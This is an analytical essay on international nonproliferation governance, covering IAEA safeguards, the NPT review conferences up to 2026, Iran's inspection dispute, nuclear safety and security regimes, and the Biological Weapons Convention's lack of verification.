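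The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, but no agency checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states are disarming. The other states therefore use the review conferences to press the five to disarm. This makes it a little unfair to compare the conferences' record with the IAEA's, because the conferences handle the question on which the parties disagree most.

### How the inspection rules grew

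Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty requires each state without nuclear weapons to agree on safeguards with the agency, but does not specify the terms. In 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all agency members, to write them. The committee finished in under a year, and the agency published the resulting model agreement in 1972.

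Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is in the facility, using measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to notice in good time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. The model agreement therefore confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities.

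In practice, inspectors mostly checked what a government chose to show them. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access to the country, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA had been inspecting declared material for years.

In 1993 the agency's secretariat started a reform known as "93+2", because it was due to take two years, in time for the 1995 review conference. The staff sorted the possible measures by whether the agency already had the legal power to use them. It could already take swabs for traces of nuclear material at places its inspectors visited, for example, but other measures needed new consent from states. The secretariat drafted a text for these, and in 1996 the Board set up a second committee open to all members to negotiate it. The committee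 finished in April 1997, and the Board approved its text, the Model Additional Protocol, a month later.

A state that accepts the protocol must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its production of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice. The state may protect commercial secrets during a visit as long as the inspectors can still resolve the question that prompted it. The five nuclear-armed parties agreed to accept some of the measures, which partly answered the complaint that only the other parties carried the burden.

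The OSPAR committee worked in much the same way, but events also helped the officials of 1997. Iraq had embarrassed the whole inspection system, and few governments wanted a neighbour to surprise them as Iraq had.

The protocol's voluntary status also helped. Each protocol is a separate agreement between the agency and one state, so the Board can approve a model but cannot impose it. States dispute whether the treaty's duty to accept safeguards already covers the new measures, and the 2010 review conference called joining a sovereign decision. A government that disliked the protocol could therefore let the model pass without adopting a protocol itself. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. Brazil has long objected to taking on more duties while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons, and Egypt points to Israel, which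 has never joined the treaty.

States can also easily use their compliance with voluntary rules as leverage. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2006 after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. It applied the protocol again from 2016 under a deal in which the major powers lifted sanctions, and stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions.

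### Three review conferences without an agreed text

The parties last agreed on a substantive text in 2010. Part of their later disagreement dates from 1995, when they had to decide whether the treaty should continue. Arab states accepted an indefinite extension alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. This issue linkage made the treaty permanent, but the zone was never created, and in 2015 the United States blocked a final text over a proposed conference on it, as Flatoff and Kimball recount. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

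In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute crisis by circulating a draft text in the second week. The 2022 conference had no comparable draft until its final week, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). Viet later spoke of four versions of the 2026 text, though there were five including the opening "Draft Zero".

| Draft | Date (May 2026) | Size | Main features |
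|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero | 6 | 13 pages, 91 operative paragraphs | A declaration of principles; covered both Iran's breaches and the attacks on its nuclear facilities |
| Rev. 1 | 13 | 14 pages | Took in some of the states' suggestions and criticisms |
| Rev. 2 | 17 | 93 operative paragraphs | Slightly longer, with the same structure |
| Rev. 3 | 21 | | Followed closed talks; still had paragraphs on nuclear sharing, North Korea and the safety of Zaporizhzhia |
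| Rev. 4 | 22 | 8 pages | Dropped all three subjects; left one paragraph, on Iran, in brackets |

Viet had hoped that the conference's committees would refine the text, but delegations proposed many amendments based on their national positions. He then took the full conference through Rev. 2 paragraph by paragraph, and after two sessions they had not finished the preamble. Elbahtimy explains that governments care intensely about a few issues and much less about the rest, so they can trade concessions only when they see the whole text at once. The day after those two sessions, Viet moved the talks into private.

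By the end, the text called for little immediate action by the five nuclear-weapon states. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five had worked together to remove specific commitments, and that the final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. The draft kept the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It also included a modest procedural gain, since the five would present reports on their own conduct for questioning. But Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft limited this to a single review cycle and to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society.

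The United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty banning nuclear tests, but most of the parties insisted on keeping it and succeeded. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), an editorial otherwise scathing about the five, calls this a bright spot. The American delegate nevertheless said on the last day that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. If so, it was willing to accept wording it had opposed in return for a text that named Iran.

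The Iran paragraph expressed concern about states that breach their safeguards agreements and ended by saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. Early drafts had mentioned both sides' grievances, but after Viet shortened the text to avoid quarrels, only the American grievance remained, which gave Iran less reason to accept it. Restoring Iran's grievance might not have helped, since Kimball reports that the United States also insisted on leaving out any condemnation of the strikes.

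A president can put a text to the conference even without consensus, which forces objectors to block it in public. Viet chose not to. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus", he told reporters, adding that he wanted to stay neutral. His choice spared the objectors embarrassment, one of the few penalties available under a consensus rule.

The conference might have failed even with different wording on Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to other disputes that had nearly come into the open, including one over North Korea. The European Leadership Network found that most states without nuclear weapons were prepared to adopt even a text that largely diluted their priorities. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters, who would have accepted the draft but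 did not much regret its loss.

Some diplomats and analysts had argued beforehand that the treaty works day to day without an agreed text. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on governments' continued investment in it. The legal obligations survive a failed conference, and inspectors can check seals without a new declaration. Any loss of support would appear slowly, perhaps with more states declining new inspection duties, so the routine work of 2026 cannot show that the failures were harmless. The next review conference is in 2031.

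### Taking the alarm to bodies that vote

States that wanted a stronger warning had already started looking for other forums. The 2010 review conference had expressed deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria took up that concern and held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion does to people and how little relief agencies could do afterwards. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the first two, but the United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna, along with more than 150 other states. The meetings did not negotiate an agreed text, so no state could use a veto to weaken their message.

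The campaign then moved to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban. The negotiating conference could also vote, and in July 2017 it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 to 1, with the Netherlands, a NATO member, voting against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty came into force in 2021 and has more than 70 parties.

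On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban did not address the security threats that made deterrence necessary, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. In 2018 all five nuclear-armed parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty said that the ban contradicted that treaty and risked undermining it.

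The evidence so far weighs against the claim that the ban treaty undermines the older one. No state has left the older treaty for the newer one, and the last draft of 2026 still mentioned the ban, according to the United Nations record of the closing session. The argument about deterrence is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how the same decades would have gone without nuclear weapons, and a long peace is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

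Critics have a stronger case on verification. The ban requires its parties to keep the safeguards they already have and, at a minimum, to accept an agreement of the 1972 type, but it does not require the Additional Protocol. If a nuclear-armed state joins, the parties must choose a "competent international authority" to verify its disarmament, and the treaty leaves most of that body's procedures for later. The negotiators could reasonably answer that nobody can settle how to dismantle an arsenal without the state that owns it, but the vote therefore produced a strong declaration and left much of the technical norm unwritten.

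The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), its declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off the trust fund meant to finance it over the longer term.

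Both texts required consensus, but the December text was far more strongly worded than the one that failed in May because the states most likely to object did not take part. However, the governments that practise deterrence had no role in writing the declaration and do not consider themselves bound by it.

The General Assembly has also voted to commission evidence. In November 2024 its disarmament committee backed a proposal by Ireland and New Zealand for an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The vote was 144 to 3, with 30 abstentions; France, Russia and Britain voted against. The full Assembly approved the proposal the following month. Britain argued that a new panel would add little because the world already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be. But the UN's last such study dates from the late 1980s, before modern climate models could estimate how soot from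 burning cities would affect harvests.

The panel's mandate covers the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, at scales from local to planetary, from the first days to the decades that follow. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 experts in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. Its findings will not be binding, and whether they change anything may depend on what governments now believe. If Barrett and Dannenberg's model of climate thresholds applies here, a finding that distant countries would starve would matter more than a more precise estimate of deaths in the cities under attack.

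### Iran and the claim that the agency is insulated

If delegation insulates technical work from politics, the IAEA should be able to carry on when the review conference cannot. It did keep taking decisions on Iran. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because, after more than six years, Iran had not resolved concerns that began when inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

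Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the Board's vote, as Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes, and the United States joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and its officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it, but the Board could not prevent its finding from being linked to the war.

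The IAEA and Iran agreed on practical arrangements for inspections in early September 2025. Later that month France, Germany and Britain used a mechanism in the Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran to restore UN sanctions, a step that no member could veto. Iran responded to this political decision by moving to suspend the technical arrangements it had agreed to only weeks earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

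| Board resolution | Content | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance, but postponed reporting it to the Security Council | 19–3 |
| November 2025 | Told Iran to disclose its enriched uranium and admit inspectors to bombed sites | 19–3 |
| June 2026 | Demanded full cooperation and access | 21–3 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3 |

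Russia and China voted against all four resolutions and could have blocked them under a consensus rule. The growing majority is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because part of the Board's membership changes every year. The larger majority also did not improve inspectors' access. Attacks hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that in June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. According to the UK government, Iran then gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the period before the September meeting, although they had been at the Bushehr power plant in early June.

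The IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Its last estimate, 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, describes the stockpile on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) attributes that date to the agency's September report. If Iran enriched this uranium further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure.

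The Board also handled its own duties politically. Its statute obliges it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it held back after the June 2025 finding and at four later meetings to give Iran time to change course. This was a defensible use of discretion, since a report might have ended any chance of cooperation, but it also turned a legal duty into a bargaining tool. When the sponsors finally asked for the report, they called their resolution "technical and balanced". Russia, China and Iran replied that it "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", in a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Both sides wanted the authority of being technical, much as Louis and Maertens would expect.

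Iran gives two reasons for refusing access. Its ambassador said that the strikes had made safe visits "materially impossible". That may be true of some bombed buildings, but it doesn't explain why Iran has also failed to provide updated reports on its nuclear material. Its president said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran has thus linked inspections that it already owes under its safeguards agreement to other things it wants.

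Inspectors gained access in Iraq because the country had been defeated in a war and the Security Council ordered it. The agency has no comparable backing in Iran. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi went to the Council in October 2026 to ask for immediate access, which he called Iran's legal obligation. When the Board last reported Iran to the Council, in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. The Board's majority could send the case to the Council again, but this time Russia and China oppose action and can veto it.

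## Nuclear accidents and nuclear terrorism: conventions, leaders' summits and IAEA standards

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, and nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. No government wants a meltdown or the theft of enough uranium for a bomb, so states agree on these aims far more than on disarmament. They disagree about who should pay and how much outsiders may see. Attention to safety peaked quickly after the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, as did attention to security when Barack Obama took up nuclear terrorism, and governments then had to turn that attention into rules.

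### What followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. In May the IAEA's Board called for two treaties, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. Experts from 62 states drafted both in less than four weeks that summer (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). The agency's members adopted them by consensus on 26 September, and 50 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed immediately.

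They could work so fast partly because much of the technical content already existed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the notification treaty built on guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 with Soviet help. The guidelines had not made Moscow report promptly. When reporters asked what a treaty would have changed, the agency's head, Hans Blix, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

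The obligation is narrow, however. A state must "forthwith" warn the countries that an accident may affect, and then tell them what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather that will carry it. The duty applies only if the release has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that could matter for another state's safety, and the state that had the accident makes that judgement first. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay over Chernobyl on officials who had not realised that contamination would leave the country, and a government could offer the same excuse under the treaty. The Netherlands wanted states to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred this and similar proposals to the Board for later discussion.

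A duty to warn costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, but rules on building and running reactors cost money all the time. Blix said in 1986 that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards. States later adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which commits them to "fundamental safety principles" and expressly not to detailed standards.

The IAEA publishes the detailed standards separately, in documents that range from general principles to guides on particular tasks. Specialised committees review the drafts under a Commission on Safety Standards. The standards do not bind a state unless it writes them into its own law or accepts the agency's help with a project. The convention took many of its principles from a 1993 IAEA publication, so experts had again written much of the content before diplomats adopted it.

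For example, the convention requires a state to keep its nuclear regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. The state must also make "all reasonably practicable improvements" to plants that existed when it joined, and plan to shut down those it cannot upgrade, though it may consider energy needs and costs when deciding how soon. Two competent regulators could apply the rule on existing plants to the same reactor and reach opposite conclusions.

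### Peer review instead of fixed standards

The convention relies on states to judge each other's reports. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the procedure, which normally runs on a three-year cycle. Each party submits a report on its own safety measures seven and a half months before a review meeting. Other parties can send written questions until four months before the meeting, and answers are due a month before it.

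At the meeting the parties divide into groups that mix countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each state presents its report to its group and answers more questions. The group then agrees by consensus on a review of that country that lists good practices and the problems to work on before the next meeting. The reviewers do not inspect plants and cannot order changes.

The pressure therefore comes from embarrassment in front of colleagues. The debates are confidential, which may make them franker but also keeps them from voters and journalists. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* drew on meeting notes that its reporters obtained under a freedom of information law. In 2005 a French envoy called the secrecy "shocking". In 2008 other parties criticised Japan for its slow reform of a reporting system that had used falsified inspection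 data, and urged it to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes.

Three years later an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people fled. The notes that Bloomberg described show that peers could identify weaknesses in a country's nuclear oversight years in advance but could not make that country act. They do not show that the reviewers foresaw the accident, because they mention earthquakes but not tsunamis. The parties have since made the process slightly more open, and the IAEA now publishes each national report within 90 days of the review meeting unless the state objects.

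### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a stricter aim to the convention's article on design and construction and applying it to old reactors as well as new ones. At the review meeting the following spring, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to call a special conference on the proposal. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them with the vote.

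Under the convention's rules, no state could have blocked the amendment alone. Such a conference must seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of all the parties can adopt an amendment. It then comes into force once three-quarters have ratified it, and only for those that have. But the working group that prepared the conference decided that it should proceed by consensus, as the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records. That decision gave a veto to the United States and Russia, which both opposed the amendment.

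The group's chairman, Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, warned that a "two tiered" system, in which only some parties had accepted the new rule, would be a clear loss. This is debatable, since a stricter rule would have made reactors safer in the countries that accepted it. But the states facing the most expensive upgrades were the least likely to ratify, so the amendment could have passed and still left many old reactors unchanged.

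Cost explains much of the opposition. Bloomberg reported that the French utility EDF was spending about $13 billion on extra safety features for 59 reactors, while American utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on around 100. That is roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. American officials also feared that the amendment would make the country look less serious about safety. China and India, which were building new reactors and would have had less to refit, gave the amendment some support. Old reactors gave Washington and Moscow a shared reason to oppose it, and they worked together even though their relations were at their worst since the Cold War because of Ukraine.

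Opponents also argued on procedural grounds that ratification would take years and that a harsher convention might put off countries already reluctant to take a full part in peer review (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). The delay was a real problem, but it was a reason to adopt an immediate declaration alongside the amendment rather than instead of it.

In February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the non-binding IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) in place of the amendment.

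| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding on every party that ratified it | Principles to guide the parties "as appropriate" |
| New plants | Must aim to prevent accidents and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site | Should aim to prevent accidents, mitigate such releases, and avoid early releases or any large enough to need long-term protective measures |
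| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Regular safety assessments, followed by "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner" |
| Follow-up | The convention's usual reports | Special attention in national reports and peer reviews; IAEA committees consider adding the principles to the safety standards |

The two texts are similar on new plants, and the declaration is more specific in places. The main retreat is on old plants. The 1994 convention already required reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when a state joined "as a matter of urgency", which is stronger than the declaration's "in a timely manner". The declaration did add regular reassessment throughout a plant's life against a stated goal, and it left the technical details to committees, which could work on them without reopening the treaty.

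Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for Switzerland and for safety worldwide in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, on ENSI's website. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" and that the resistance had been mainly political. Berdennikov (2015) was more positive in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*, saying that a main outcome for Russia was that the convention had stayed intact and the parties had not split.

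At the latest review meeting, in April 2026, the parties reported that they were still acting in line with the declaration's principles, although this is their own account of their conduct. According to IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), the parties asked each other 5,481 written questions during the peer review and left only 79 unanswered. Thirteen of the 98 parties submitted no report, but none of the 13 has a nuclear power plant. A more serious gap is that Iran, which operates the Bushehr plant, has never joined the convention.

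The meeting also had to deal with Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia tried to report on as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) urged the meeting to reject this because only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant. The summary needed consensus, so either side could have blocked it. The final text noted that one unnamed party had lost control of an installation through armed conflict, and a footnote referred readers to another document for the conflicting statements. Russia had blocked agreement at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the same plant. In Vienna, delegates kept the dispute out of the main text, which was easier because the summary mainly recorded technical work and did not have to state a common view of the war.

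### Four summits on nuclear terrorism

Nuclear terrorism reached the top of the agenda without a disaster to prompt it. In Prague in April 2009, Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later, 47 countries met in Washington at his invitation, and 38 of them sent their head of state or government. *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021), an article on the process, credits the summits with bringing to leaders a subject that experts had previously discussed among themselves.

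Each summit adopted a cautious communiqué by consensus. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* describes the recommendations in these communiqués as voluntary and heavily qualified. The summits achieved more through pledges that did not need everyone's agreement. One kind was the "house gift", in which a country promised to do something itself, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. In 2010, 30 countries made 67 such promises, and they had carried out about 80 per cent of them by the next summit. Leaders wanted something to announce, and they knew they would have to report on it when they met again in two years.

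The second kind, the "gift basket", was a joint pledge by willing countries. In 2014 the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands led 32 other states in promising to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations and to invite outside reviews. The pledge turned existing, voluntary technical guidance into a political commitment. China and India joined in 2016. Under a consensus rule, their earlier reluctance might have stopped the other 35 states from promising anything.

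The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that states removed or diluted highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Fourteen countries and Taiwan reported that they had cleared their territory. Ukraine shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. A later count, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation helped to publicise, found more than 935 actions by the 53 participating states.

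The summits also helped to revive a stalled treaty amendment. The original Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered material in international transport. In 2005, states agreed to extend it to nuclear facilities and to material used or stored domestically, but too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Leaders pressed each other to ratify, and more than 80 states did so between 2009 and May 2016, when the amendment entered into force.

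It is unclear how much of this the summits caused. The White House was assessing its own project, and some governments surely pledged what they had already planned to do. The number of actions also doesn't measure their importance, since a training course and the removal of a bomb's worth of uranium each count as one. The evidence of the summits' influence is more convincing for ratification, because the communiqués had explicitly called for it and several governments had promised it in Seoul. The summits also left out military stocks, so their success applies to only part of the roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material that the White House cited as the threat.

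### Handing the work to the IAEA

At the last summit, in 2016, participants adopted five action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, the police organisation INTERPOL and two voluntary partnerships against nuclear terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Action Plan in Support of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016) gave the agency the "central role" in strengthening nuclear security. Forty states agreed to form a contact group, open to newcomers, so that the senior officials who had prepared the summits would keep meeting.

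This was a weak form of delegation, because the some 50 governments making the request could not give orders to an agency with three times as many members. The Belfer Center's *The Nuclear Security Summit and the IAEA* points out that the plan separated steps participants promised to take themselves from those they could only "advocate" that the agency pursue, and criticises the plan for avoiding specifics. The plans were also voluntary for the states that had adopted them.

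The IAEA had already begun to hold its own ministerial conferences on nuclear security, which all its members could attend.

| Meeting | Who came | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, Washington, 2010 | 47 countries | Communiqué, work plan, 67 national pledges |
| Summit, Seoul, 2012 | 53 countries | Communiqué, 13 gift baskets |
| IAEA conference, 2013 | 125 countries, 34 ministers | Consensus declaration without specific commitments |
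| Summit, The Hague, 2014 | 53 countries | Communiqué, 14 gift baskets |
| Summit, Washington, 2016 | 52 countries; Russia stayed away | Communiqué, 21 gift baskets, five action plans |
| IAEA conference, 2016 | 47 ministers | Consensus declaration |
| IAEA conference, 2020 | 53 ministers | Consensus declaration |
| IAEA conference, 2024 | 142 countries, 17 ministers | No agreed declaration |

The 2024 conference failed to agree on a declaration because Iran objected to wording on gender diversity, a secondary subject, according to the diplomats' account in Roth's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (2024). The wording had first appeared in the 2020 text, and by this account every other country was ready to accept it. The IAEA's *Co-Presidents' Report* (2024) says only that "many" member states had agreed on the main points of the draft.

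The conference's co-presidents, Australia and Kazakhstan, instead issued a joint statement and invited countries to endorse it in their speeches, which most did. Davenport (2024), in *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA*, describes the statement as essentially the draft declaration, whereas Roth considers it bolder than anything that could have won consensus. It warned for the first time that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities could compromise nuclear security, clearly alluding to Zaporizhzhia. Roth concludes that giving up unanimity may be worth it for a stronger text. The co-presidents lost little beyond one state's agreement, but losing Russia's or Pakistan's would be more serious because their nuclear material matters more to the outcome.

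The loss of the declaration does not seem to have interrupted technical work. The experts went ahead with the conference's 52 technical sessions, and the agency continued its work on guidance. In 2025 it was revising its four main documents on nuclear security, according to a committee report published by WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport. One of these contains the 2011 recommendations on guarding material and facilities, which predate cheap drones.

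### What a small forum can and cannot do

The summits moved faster than the IAEA conferences and produced far more specific promises, partly because the host could choose the guests. Iran was never invited, so it could not object. But the summits and conferences were also held at different times. Roth writes that political attention to nuclear security had peaked several years before the last summit, and that American cooperation with Russia was collapsing by then. A fifth summit in 2018 might therefore have disappointed too.

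Inviting only some states to a summit causes problems when the results are meant to guide every state. Russia stayed away in 2016 after objecting that a limited group of states was trying to steer organisations that many others belonged to. The objection had some basis, since the action plans were meant to influence the IAEA's work, though it also suited a government that had fallen out with the host over Crimea. Russia's absence mattered in practice because the country holds one of the largest stocks of weapons-usable material and exports more reactors than any other.

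The summits were also poor at sustaining progress. By 2020 the contact group was struggling to find a new leader, India had not held a follow-up summit it had promised for 2018, and many of the action plans were unfinished. Roth lists the 2014 pledge to follow the IAEA's recommendations among the commitments that have faded. By 2023, half of the countries with weapons-usable material had slipped back on measures that reassure others about their security, partly because the pandemic suspended the IAEA's review missions. Uranium that has left a country is unlikely to return, but guards, inspections and reviews need attention every year, and the leaders who had provided that attention were no longer meeting.

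The amended physical protection convention may be the summits' most lasting contribution, because it gives states a reason to keep meeting that does not depend on any one leader. Its parties met in Vienna in March 2022, about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still agreed on an outcome document by consensus (Case Lackner, 2024). Iran, which is not a party, could not block it. A majority of the parties then requested a second conference, which is enough under the convention to have one called. *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025) gives the planned dates as 5 to 9 April 2027.

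## Biological weapons: a ban without a specialist agency

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no board that can vote, whereas the IAEA still has both when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty fail to agree. The convention's parties handle everything, from declarations against germ warfare to the staffing of a database, in meetings that decide by consensus. Those meetings have added little to the convention since it came into force in 1975.

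### What the convention bans and what it lacks

Nearly 190 states belong to the convention, which opened for signature in 1972. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They must also destroy any biological weapons they have and must not help anyone else get them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of such weapons in war.

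The ban depends on purpose, a principle lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2026) explains that the criterion extends the ban to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The criterion also makes compliance hard to check, because the same culture can be legal in one building and illegal in another.

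In a message to the parties in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

The convention's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva. The parties gave it three posts in 2006 and a fourth for 2023 to 2027. The convention's budget, then about $1.4 million a year, was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, as the philosopher Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020). The unit collects annual reports in which states describe their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. States agreed in 1986 to exchange this information, but in many years about half of them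 have sent nothing, and the unit has no authority to question what it receives.

The Soviet Union exploited these gaps. It joined the convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and asked the Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's evidence was thin, but there was no neutral inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories and reported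 finding nothing.

### The attempt to add inspections

In 1991 the parties could not agree on whether verification was possible, so their review conference gave the question to a group of government experts, known as VEREX. The group was to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", not whether states wanted them. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired its four meetings in 1992 and 1993.

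The experts assessed 21 measures, including satellite imagery, surveys of scientific publications, compulsory declarations, sampling and permanent monitoring of a site. They considered what each could reveal, what it would cost and whether it would expose trade secrets. They agreed that no single measure would be enough, but that some would work better together, such as a declaration followed by a visit to check it.

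This modest finding was enough for a special conference in 1994 to create the Ad Hoc Group, which was to draft a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate was much wider than VEREX's and covered verification, definitions, the annual reports and help with peaceful biology. The experts' technical question therefore became part of a package negotiated by states with very different aims.

The Ad Hoc Group, also under Tóth, started work in January 1995. Its draft filled up with bracketed text, and in March 2001 Tóth issued a clean version of about 200 pages with his own compromises in place of the brackets. This draft protocol had four main elements:

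- States would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous agents.
- Inspectors would visit a random selection of declared sites, and could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.
- States could request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility, even an undeclared one.
- A new organisation, with an executive council that could vote, would run the system and promote scientific cooperation.

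On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text even with changes. He said it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would do little to catch cheats.

Most delegations, including America's European allies, were ready to finish the text, but others had reservations too. China and Pakistan were wary of intrusive visits. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to limit the export controls that Western suppliers coordinate. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which critics thought would weaken the general purpose criterion. The American drug industry's trade association opposed routine visits, partly because a single sample from a fermenter could give away a valuable production strain.

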